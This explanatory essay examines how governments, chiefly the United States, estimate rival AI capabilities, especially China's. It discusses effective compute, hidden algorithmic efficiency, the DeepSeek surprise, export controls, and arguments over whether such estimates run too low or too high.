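# Hidden algorithmic progress and errors in government estimates of rival AI

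## What outsiders can and cannot see of a rival's AI programme

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) try to work out how capable a rival's systems are, how fast they are improving and how the rival intends to use them. An intelligence estimate is a government's judgement, under uncertainty, of what a rival has or will have. Such estimates inform decisions about export controls, research budgets, military planning and, in the extreme case, preventive action, meaning sabotage or force now to stop a rival becoming stronger later.

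A rival's AI capability is particularly hard to estimate because it depends partly on methods that outsiders may not see. They can count the chips, buildings and power lines, at least roughly, but a company can keep on its own servers the ideas, code and data that turn this equipment into a capable system. Analysts disagree about whether this imbalance leads governments to underestimate or overestimate rivals, and the disagreement grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which surprised many in Washington.

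Most of the public evidence concerns American estimates of China, but Chinese agencies also study the American industry. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, has a team that gathers intelligence on the chip sector. The ministry's conclusions are not public.

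### The inputs to a model and the traces they leave

A developer trains an AI model by running a very large number of calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. The model's capability depends on compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI, which analysts measure in chips, operations or electrical power. Algorithms are the methods used, including the model's design and training procedure. Data are the text, code, images and worked problems the model learns from.

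Compute leaves the most traces. A single H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of these chips needs as much power as a small city, according to the draft treaty and commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Even commercial satellites can photograph the transmission lines that feed such a site. Sales records also capture much of the existing hardware, because three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the specialised memory that AI chips require, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

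*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts by Epoch AI, a private research group, to show how much outsiders can learn from such records. Of roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed a further 1.12 million to China without tracing them to particular companies, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Locating chips is harder than tracing ownership. The data centres Epoch has identified house only 15 per cent of the total, although Epoch looked only for large sites it could verify from permits, company documents and satellite images.

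These methods work less well on smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. Below that, a data centre begins to look like an ordinary building, distinguished mainly by its cooling equipment. Satellite images reveal little about the purpose of even a large site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellites as highly feasible for spotting the construction of data centres, chip factories and power works, but unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Thermal imaging can help show whether a site is in use, because chips that run around the clock keep a building at a steady temperature.

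A rival can also hide compute on purpose. Current and former officials from several governments told Buckley and Barnes, on condition of anonymity, that China's Ministry of State Security has for at least two years helped Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country. Sales records may list smuggled chips under a false buyer or in the wrong country. Any count of China's compute is therefore an estimate, and it is more likely to be too low than too high.

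Outsiders can see some of the data used to train a rival's models. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, developers feed a model a large share of the public internet. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so Chinese and American laboratories largely pre-train on the same, mostly Western, text. In post-training, developers refine the model with specialised examples, human feedback and practice tasks that they make in-house or buy privately. Qian cites the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that post-training took about 5 per cent of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, in early 2024 and projects that it will take 55 per cent by late 2026. If Chinese developers have moved the same way, a growing part of what makes their models good comes from material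 that outsiders do not see.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of the stronger model's capability. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities that its developers extracted from American models. If so, American companies are in a position to notice one of the inputs to China's progress, because the queries used for distillation arrive on their own systems.

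Algorithms leave the fewest traces. A better training method may amount to a few pages of code, or to a finding about which mixture of data works best, and it needs no new building. Developers publish a good deal, and many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. But developers choose what to publish, and they publish it after the work is done. Outsiders do not see failed experiments, improvements that a company is saving for its next product, or a company's internal models, which it has trained and may be using but has not released. Nor can they tell from overhead images of a data centre whether a training run has produced a disappointment or a large advance.

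### Effective compute

Researchers combine the visible and the hidden inputs in a quantity called effective compute:

E = C × A

C is physical compute. A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute through better methods and data, relative to a baseline where A equals 1. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of a new technique that lets a developer reach the same capability with a quarter of the compute. A has then risen fourfold, and the developer can either save three-quarters of its budget or train a model that would previously have required four times the compute.

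Suppose two countries each use 100 units of compute to train their best model. The first uses the baseline methods, so its effective compute is 100 × 1 = 100. Developers in the second have found a better training procedure and cleaner data, which together give A = 4 and an effective compute of 100 × 4 = 400. An observer who counts chips and megawatts will report that the two are equal, but the first country would need four times the hardware to match the second without improving its methods.

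Differences of this kind do occur. The Epoch essay compares OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in 2025. The two used the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. The comparison shows what five years of better methods and data can do with the same compute. There is much less evidence on how far two rivals might differ at the same time, which is what matters when estimating a rival's capabilities. An earlier paper by the same author assumed that software quality was the same across all laboratories at any given time, an assumption the essay calls "clearly false".

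Under this formula, uncertainty about A can greatly change an estimate of effective compute even when C is fairly well known. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* cites a July 2026 United Nations report that puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. If American developers are on average twice as efficient as Chinese ones, the ratio in effective compute is ten to one. If Chinese developers are twice as efficient, perhaps because scarcity has forced them to economise, it is two and a half to one. Both factors of two are hypothetical, but satellite images and sales records could not rule out either.

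This account simplifies two things. Companies divide their chips between experiments, training and serving customers, so only part of a national total goes into any one model, and outsiders have to guess at the division. A also depends on C, because some improvements in model design help more in larger training runs, so the country with more hardware may gain more from the same idea.

### Who makes the estimates

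In the United States, the intelligence agencies are formally responsible for assessing rival AI programmes, and they can add intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images to public information. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, combines their judgements in an annual threat assessment for Congress, with an unclassified version for the public.

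The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, so it learns what Chinese companies ask to buy. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported that the department had cleared about ten of them, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but that no chips had arrived because Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic suppliers. A count of approved licences would therefore have overstated the number of chips delivered.

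The U.S. Department of Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and foreign models. The department tasked it with assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition. The center is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with an executive order in which President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" across the government. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes this change at NASA.

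CAISI has agreements to evaluate some American companies' models before deployment, but no comparable agreement with a Chinese company is on public record. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST, CAISI's parent institute, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to such evaluations, in addition to earlier partnerships. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which CAISI completed after the model's release on June 16, 2026. According to the same page, the centre works with the intelligence agencies on methods and assessments. That link may become closer. In October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar, and CNA's *US AI testing agency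 officials to move to White House* relays a report that the administration plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

Congressional committees run their own investigations, and the House Homeland Security Committee attached a classified annex to its November report. Outside government, Epoch AI counts chips and data centres and compares models on a common index, while Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes model rankings. Journalists and officials rely heavily on these private figures, partly because there are so few official ones.

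### What an estimate can get wrong

The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) public threat assessment contains no figure for China's compute or for its distance behind the United States, and no judgement about Chinese algorithms. The agencies called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and wrote that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". They attributed China's spread of AI at home and abroad to a "sizeable talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding, and burgeoning global partnerships". AI was far more prominent in this assessment than in those of 2024 and 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies did give numbers on other subjects, such as an estimate that al-Qa'ida has between 15,000 and 28,000 members. A classified version may well include more on AI, since the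 National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more detail in classified settings.

An estimate of a rival's AI can be wrong about the present level, the rate of progress, the size of the gap or the rival's intentions, and it can be wrong about one of these without being wrong about the others. The present level is what the rival's best models can do today. Anyone can test a released model, so the main uncertainty is about internal ones. When the agencies call China the most capable competitor, they are ranking it above other challengers, which gives little information about what its models can do.

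The rate of progress is how quickly that level is rising. An analyst may describe today's models accurately and still miss that a new method has doubled the pace. The threat assessment refers to the "robust progress" of other global powers but gives no further detail.

The capability gap is how far one country's best models trail another's, usually measured in months. It depends on how fast the leader has been improving as well as on how far behind the rival scores. If a rival scores ten points below the leader on a test, it is six months behind if the leader has been gaining twenty points a year, but only three months behind if the leader has been gaining forty. Published figures therefore vary with the measure and the date. The Cipher Brief mentions assessments of three to six months for open Chinese models alongside an Epoch estimate of about seven. By late November, Ahmed (2026) gave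 a figure of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Intention is what the rival's leaders want to achieve in AI and how they would use it. The assessment's sentence about 2030 describes intention. The evidence consists largely of plans and speeches. Buckley and Barnes report, for example, that in January 2026 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to take "extraordinary measures" to obtain core technologies. Such statements are easy to collect, but they don't show how close a government is to leading by 2030.

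Analysts disagree about how hidden progress affects these judgements. Some hold that governments underestimate rival AI because they count the chips they can see and miss gains in algorithmic efficiency and internal models. Others hold that governments overestimate it. Qian argues that American observers mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. A third group holds that secrecy makes estimates more uncertain without pushing them mostly in one direction. The security specialist Carlos Perez, for example, told The Cipher Brief that the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

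## The case that governments underestimate rival AI

Most of the evidence that governments underestimate rival AI comes from DeepSeek's release of V3, a general language model, in December 2024, and then of R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion essay published by The Cipher Brief in early 2025. Tim Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, told a subcommittee of the House Science Committee that DeepSeek had published its research and made no secret of using American chips, "and yet its impact caught Washington off guard" (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025). He compared the episode with Huawei's release in 2023 of a smartphone whose Chinese-made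 chip was more advanced than Washington had thought possible.

These writers attribute the surprise to habits that each make a rival look weaker than it is, rather than to bad luck. They say analysts overlook efficiency gains, assume that export controls work as intended, watch armies more closely than companies, and rarely talk to the engineers who could correct them. If all four errors push the same way, they add up instead of cancelling out, and making more estimates the same way would not remove the resulting bias.

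### Efficiency gains that count as zero

An analyst who knows how many chips a rival has, but not its methods, still has to assume some value for its algorithmic efficiency. The easiest choice is the efficiency of models the analyst already knows. In the formula E = C × A, that means leaving A at 1, which assumes the rival has made no hidden improvements, even if the analyst didn't intend to assume that.

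Figures in Fist's testimony show how large the resulting error could be. V3 performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that reportedly finished training about eight months earlier. By one outside estimate, training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.65 × 10^25 calculations. Fist calculated that this would have required about 20,000 H800s, the Nvidia chips available to DeepSeek, running for three months. By the same method, V3 needed about 2,000. An analyst who knew about those 2,000 chips and assumed that DeepSeek was as efficient as Anthropic would have underestimated DeepSeek's effective compute by a factor of ten.

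Some of that gap was predictable. Fist notes that the industry-wide cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold each year, and concludes that V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend. Eight months at that rate would cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, which leaves a further factor of four to explain. The explanation may be DeepSeek's own methods, distillation from American models, or errors in the inputs, since the figure for Claude is an outsider's estimate and the cost of V3 is DeepSeek's own claim. Still, an analyst who had applied the industry trend would have been much closer than one who left A at 1.

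In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (2026), Maria Langan Riekhof and Herb Lin of Stanford's Hoover Institution explain why outside observers did not expect the savings. They write that Chinese engineers wrote software that exploited the particular characteristics of the chips they had. Programmers had known this technique for decades, but it fell out of favour as computing power became cheap and plentiful. Observers had come to assume that better hardware was always the answer, so they did not consider that a country short of the best chips might take another route. Langan Riekhof and Lin call this a "failure of imagination".

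### Export controls treated as a ceiling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. An analyst who assumes that the restrictions work as intended will infer an upper limit on China's compute, and therefore on the capability of its models. CSIS, a Washington research institute, wrote in its commentary *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that DeepSeek's R1 model appeared "contrary to what export controls promised".

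Many chips still reached China, most of them legally, which weakens the assumption. Nvidia sold more than a million H20s there in 2024, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia could sell without a licence until April 2025. Huawei, the leading domestic supplier, sold about 200,000 AI chips in 2024. Huawei was also rumoured to have obtained chips from TSMC in violation of the controls, and MERICS considered the rumours credible.

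Chip shortages can also push a rival to develop more efficient methods. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller, quoted in CSET's *DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model*, thought the controls had probably pushed DeepSeek to save memory and use synthetic training data, giving Chinese firms a reason to find "algorithmic workarounds". Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, made the same point in The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*. Suppose controls halve a country's chips and its developers respond by doubling their efficiency. Their effective compute has not changed, but an analyst who counts only the lost chips will report that it has fallen by half.

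The assumption is exaggerated, but it has some basis. Fist quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company's problem was never money but "the embargo on high-end chips". MERICS reports that DeepSeek judged Huawei's best chip at the time inadequate for training large models. An analyst who took R1 as proof that the controls had no effect would also have been wrong.

### Collection aimed at military targets

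DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou. An intelligence service organised around missiles, ships and weapons institutes would have had little reason to watch it. The Cipher Brief argued that most American collection and analysis remained "heavily focused on traditional national security threats" while the most important work in AI was going on inside companies.

Chip Usher, who directs intelligence work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, drew a similar conclusion in the Cipher Brief interviews. He guessed that the agencies had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough, and said they needed to change whom they gathered intelligence on. But he had no access to current intelligence and was judging from the reactions of markets and officials.

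Such neglect would seem reasonable to anyone who believed that China only copies, since its laboratories would then hold little that an intelligence service needs to learn. Ewbank said many American security officials still saw China this way, as a "smash-and-grab" operation that steals data and intellectual property. Witnesses at the hearing where Fist testified also cautioned against dismissing Chinese gains as imitation, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025).

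The Cipher Brief essay proposed a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, built from an existing office under the Director of National Intelligence, with the authority to plan intelligence collection and deal with private companies. In 2025 the House select committee on China urged agencies to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise" from advanced AI. It wanted the Commerce Department and others to prepare contingency plans and monitor China's progress towards highly advanced systems, perhaps by identifying the most important organisations, researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks. Much of that list concerns hardware, but the underestimate of DeepSeek arose from its methods, and researchers are the best lead to those.

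### Rules that keep analysts from experts

According to an essay in The Cipher Brief, American intelligence analysts must pass a demanding review before calling an engineer at an American AI company, because their agencies treat such contact as "foreign intelligence collection". The essay proposed looser rules and regular, mostly unclassified exchanges.

Fist thought that contact alone would not be enough, because the government lacked people who could interpret what they heard. He asked for a team that would predict the capabilities of unreleased models from research papers, code and indirect signals. It would also interpret foreign chip designs, combine intelligence reports with information from American developers, and forecast the consequences for security, especially in cyber and biological weapons. He wanted it to include people who had worked on the most advanced models. Most of them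 were outside government and many were in their twenties, while the median age of federal scientists and engineers was over 45. Without such a team, he said, the government had based its first reaction to DeepSeek on DeepSeek's own account of its capabilities.

The government has since built up part of this capacity. At a later hearing with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, a lawmaker praised CAISI for its report on DeepSeek the previous autumn, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records. But that report and the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 covered models that anyone could already download, whereas Fist's first request was for forecasts of models that nobody outside the company had seen.

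Better access to industry would not necessarily have prevented the surprise over DeepSeek. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The newspaper also reported that Katrina Mulligan, who manages OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, said DeepSeek then stunned industry as well as government.

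### A secret chipmaking machine

Hardware progress can also stay hidden. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits on silicon with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* revealed that a team in Shenzhen had completed a working prototype of such a machine early that year.

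Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's machines. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor. At least some recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use those names at work. Huawei, which coordinates the effort, isolated its teams from one another. Intermediary companies sometimes disguised the final buyer of parts. In April 2025, after the team had finished the prototype, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

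China's prototype chipmaking machine supports the view that governments underestimate rivals, because even an analyst who counted China's existing chips perfectly could have been wrong about its future supply. But the machine had produced no working chips by the time of the report. The government's target for working chips was 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Reuters compared that date with analysts' expectation that China would need a decade to match the West. The two are not equivalent, because making a first working chip is much easier than matching the leading manufacturers. ASML built a prototype in 2001, but its technology did not produce commercially available chips until 2019. Reuters' sources also said that the Chinese team was struggling to obtain precision optics and that export controls had slowed China's progress for years.

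The project also left public traces. A team under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, filed eight patents on extreme-ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. An optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, and auction sites in China listed older ASML equipment. An attentive outsider could have learned from these that China was making a serious effort, but not that the machine already worked.

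### Was the problem secrecy or attention?

Langan Riekhof and Lin raise the main difficulty for this argument. They write that R1 shocked the American policy community but not most AI researchers, and that the shock was "not due to a lack of information". Academic papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened, but officials seldom spoke to the people who followed it. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, similarly said in the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough* that DeepSeek had not surprised any of the university's AI faculty.

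The Cipher Brief listed signs dating back to 2023, the year DeepSeek was founded. Chinese media profiles described the company's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, its presence in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district, and its 1,950-square-metre office. The private firm SemiAnalysis had published several articles and observations about DeepSeek's capabilities. DeepSeek also named its staff in its public papers. Hoover Institution researchers reviewed the records of 211 of the 223 authors credited on five of those papers.

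If the information was public, secrecy explains less than supporters of this view sometimes claim. Misplaced faith in export controls, a focus on military targets and rules against talking to industry would cause mistakes even if every laboratory published everything. Only the neglect of efficiency gains depends on progress being hidden, and DeepSeek had described much of its progress in its papers. In that case, governments could fix the problem by having more people read the papers and ask researchers about them, which is easier than infiltrating a foreign laboratory.

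Supporters can fairly reply that the signs are much clearer in retrospect, and the Cipher Brief essay concedes that it has the benefit of hindsight. It suggests that analysts could have started from Hangzhou because the city had China's largest programme of vouchers for computing power, worth up to 250 million yuan a year. But MERICS puts Shenzhen's programme at up to 500 million, so unless Shenzhen expanded its scheme later, an analyst guided by the size of these programmes would have looked there first. A large office and an ambitious founder suggested that DeepSeek was serious, but not that it could match an American model with a tenth of the compute. The Hoover researchers collected their data in February 2025, when it was already clear which company to examine.

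DeepSeek is also a favourable case for the claim that attention would have been enough, because it publishes so much. Outsiders could learn far less about a developer that kept its methods and best models secret. The lithography project is closer to that situation, and there outsiders could see the effort but not the result in the public record. How often Chinese AI laboratories hide such advances is unknown, so the part of the argument that depends most on secrecy has the least evidence.

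An official's surprise also does not show that the government's estimate was wrong. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, and the agencies' classified assessments are not public. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that leaders can be surprised even after a warning, because the warning came too early, seemed improbable or did not fit their agenda. Officials may also have been wrong about only part of the picture. Fist rejected the comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, because he judged DeepSeek's best work to be about eight months behind the leading American models. By that estimate, the size of the gap was less surprising than the low cost and the identity of the company.

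Too little collection and too few conversations leave analysts uncertain, but uncertainty alone doesn't make their estimates too low. They underestimate a rival when they fill the gaps by assuming it is backward, as many Americans did with the Soviet Union before its first atomic test in 1949, which came years earlier than American estimates had predicted. Ewbank's "smash-and-grab" remark suggests that many officials thought of China in a similar way until R1. That may have changed, since Qian finds many people "still living in the DeepSeek shock" and worrying that China has a secret advantage that the tests do not capture.

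## The case that governments overestimate rival AI

Qian, a scholar at the AI policy research centre GovAI, tried to explain why the fear of a secret Chinese advantage persists. She was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had argued that American companies could slow their work only as much as their lead over China allowed. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, no one seemed to have a clear answer. She writes that evaluations had put Chinese models behind American ones throughout the previous year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up or about to win. She argues that they mistook ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and a few examples for the whole landscape.

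Most of the error Qian describes concerns the future. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." That figure is close to private measurements, so Sacks did not exaggerate how good Chinese models already were. If he overestimated anything, it was how easily China could erase the lead. Qian is also describing the beliefs of officials, companies and commentators as a group, not the intelligence agencies' formal estimates, which are mostly classified. Her argument applies to governments to the extent that officials share or act on those beliefs.

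### Talent, electricity and data

The argument that China has an advantage in talent often rests on a few well-known people who came home from the United States, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Qian counters that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and that researchers from China made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and their shortage of compute leaves researchers less room to try new ideas. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

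These figures show that few established researchers have gone back to China. They are weaker evidence about younger people who never left. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more and more of them stay there to work. The headcount is also ambiguous. A company that comes within months of the leaders with a twentieth of the staff may be relying on other people's work, or it may be unusually productive. The second possibility is what worries those who think governments underestimate China.

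Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives the electricity figures that most impress American observers. Since 2020 China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and it has 39 nuclear plants under construction while the United States has none. Qian answers that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, that China has less electricity per person than the United States, and that power cannot replace the advanced chips and memory China lacks.

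Her weakest reply is the comparison per person, because a data centre needs spare capacity on the local grid, whatever the average citizen uses. Her point about chips is much stronger, and the Freedom Frequency essay accepts it, describing China as "severely compute-constrained". The essay adds that if China solved that problem, it would have almost every other advantage. Cheap power therefore helps China's best models fairly little now, but could help them a great deal after a breakthrough in chipmaking.

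Even a finished data centre may add little to a country's usable compute. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* describes local governments that raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without considering whether there was enough power or demand. An observer who counted those buildings from satellite images would credit China with compute that nobody was using. Sales records miss smuggled chips, which leads to an undercount instead.

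People who believe China has a data advantage point to its surveillance system and its treatment of data as a strategic national asset. Qian objects, first, that developers everywhere pre-train on much the same public internet. The Chinese platforms that might add something, such as WeChat and the social network Rednote, block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little incentive to trade data with each other. Second, she argues that raw data matters less as developers shift their compute to post-training. In the SemiAnalysis projection for OpenAI and Anthropic, pre-training's share of compute falls from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026. Qian judges the Chinese industry that makes post-training data to be at a very early stage, and street surveillance footage does not teach a model to write software.

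Her argument about data is persuasive for language models but less so for robots and weapons, where video and sensor records may be the specialised data a developer needs.

### Plans, showcases and results

China's central government publishes its goals, so foreign analysts can read them in translation within days. In 2017 the State Council, its cabinet, announced that China should become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* notes that OpenAI has since claimed China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and the American threat assessment of 2026 gives the same year. Repeating the date makes it more familiar, but it isn't evidence that China is on course to meet the goal.

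Finding out what a plan achieved takes much longer. In December 2024, China launched its AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy. The following September, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the initiative had worked mostly as a "rallying signal" to mobilise resources. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, gave reasons for doubt, including indebted local governments, falling private investment and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing businesses. He also saw reasons for optimism, among them that the plan might free up data for training. MERICS noted that many Chinese AI companies were struggling to make a profit, and suggested judging the plan by productivity per worker instead of the number of robots deployed.

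CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that surveys disagree about whether Chinese firms use AI more than American ones, with results depending on who was surveyed and what was counted. An analyst can therefore find a survey to support either side.

Central government documents also make the Chinese industry look more unified than it is. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records of generative AI models that companies had filed with Chinese regulators by November 2025. She concluded that the industry was "a free-for-all, not a central plan". Someone who read only the national strategy would picture a single programme, and might add together the budgets and staff of companies that compete for the same chips.

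In one fairly clear case, an official body mistook resources for capability. The 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI policy, suggested that China was poised to overtake the United States in its capacity to develop novel AI advances, according to the journal China Leadership Monitor. The commission cited China's share of top-cited papers and its investment in start-ups. Five years later, American companies still make the strongest models. This does not strictly refute the forecast, because no test of models directly measures a capacity to innovate, but the report did lead readers to expect a change of leadership that has not happened.

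People judged Chinese AI as a whole by DeepSeek. The company said it had trained its model for about $6 million, and after the release Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Some observers warned at once against taking the claim at face value. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, recorded the view that the company might have used more compute and money than it admitted. 80,000 Hours writes that people who concluded that China had caught up "were only half right", since Chinese models were still about six months behind almost two years later. So the government, having paid too little attention to DeepSeek before January 2025, risked inferring too much from it afterwards.

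### The programme nobody can rule out

Secrecy makes these mistakes harder to correct. If an official believes that China has a hidden model better than any it has released, test results for the released models cannot change the official's mind, because outsiders cannot test the hidden one. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a hypothetical future in which a Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, stays inside laboratories and ministries. Outsiders would hear only rumours, which they might also hear if no such model existed.

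Failing to find a secret programme is still some evidence against it, and how much depends on how good the search was. Let p be the probability an analyst gives to the programme beforehand, and d the chance that a search would detect it if it were real. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the probability that a rival has a hidden programme is 10 per cent before a search. If the search would detect a real programme nine times in ten, finding nothing reduces the probability to about 1 per cent. If it would do so only three times in ten, the probability falls only to about 7 per cent. Searching for a data centre the size of a small city is closer to the first case, while searching for a new training method is closer to the second, so even an extensive search that finds no new method does little to reduce the suspicion.

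None of this makes an estimate too high by itself, since an analyst who says "7 per cent" has made no mistake. The estimate becomes too high when an analyst writes that nobody can rule the programme out and a reader takes this to mean that it probably exists. Nobody can rule out a hidden failure either, such as a very large Chinese training run that produced a poor model, but officials have less reason to ask about one.

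One reason is that officials are penalised more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm. Let M be the penalty for failing to warn about a real threat, and F the penalty for a false alarm. An official who wants to minimise the expected penalty will warn whenever the probability of the threat exceeds F / (F + M). If M is nine times F, that threshold is 10 per cent, so the official may warn of something he thinks is nearly 90 per cent likely not to exist. That can be sensible for the official, and even for the country, as long as nobody takes the warning to mean that the threat is likely.

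The evidence that American officials face such incentives over Chinese AI is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Companies that want contracts or looser rules also have reasons to warn about Chinese AI. In the clearest public case of blame, lawmakers and commentators faulted Washington for a miss, asking why R1 had surprised it.

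R1 also counts against this explanation, because if officials warned about everything with a 10 per cent chance of being real, someone should have warned about DeepSeek. One answer is that unequal blame affects only the threats an official has already thought of. Few officials had thought of a hedge fund's AI laboratory before 2025, but many have since worried about another.

### Whether China is running the same race

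American estimates often assume that China, like the leading American companies, wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House select committee on China in April that Chinese policymakers instead wanted a general-purpose technology to improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services. If he is right, analysts who treat all Chinese spending on AI as spending on the most advanced models are likely to overestimate what those models will do.

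Spending figures partly support his account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI."

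He said China was concentrating on efficiency, adoption, the use of AI in physical machines, and self-sufficiency in chips. Chinese developers rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. They also use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computation. Both make a model cheaper to run. An outsider who sees the low price could easily conclude that Chinese methods are better all round, but the savings may do little to improve the best model's capabilities.

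The Chinese robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the Chinese government has made robots a priority for a new $138 billion venture fund. Participants in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* similarly placed the United States ahead in advanced software and China ahead in physical AI.

The evidence that China's aims are modest has limits. Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, and a local government may back AGI work that the central government does not. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes AGI initiatives in the city and argues that exposing AI to real-world problems supports "China's march to general AI". The Freedom Frequency essay also reports that some Chinese researchers think combining models with robots is a better path to general intelligence than building ever larger models. For them,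 putting AI in factories is a different route to the same goal, so an analyst would be mistaken to take it as proof of modest aims.

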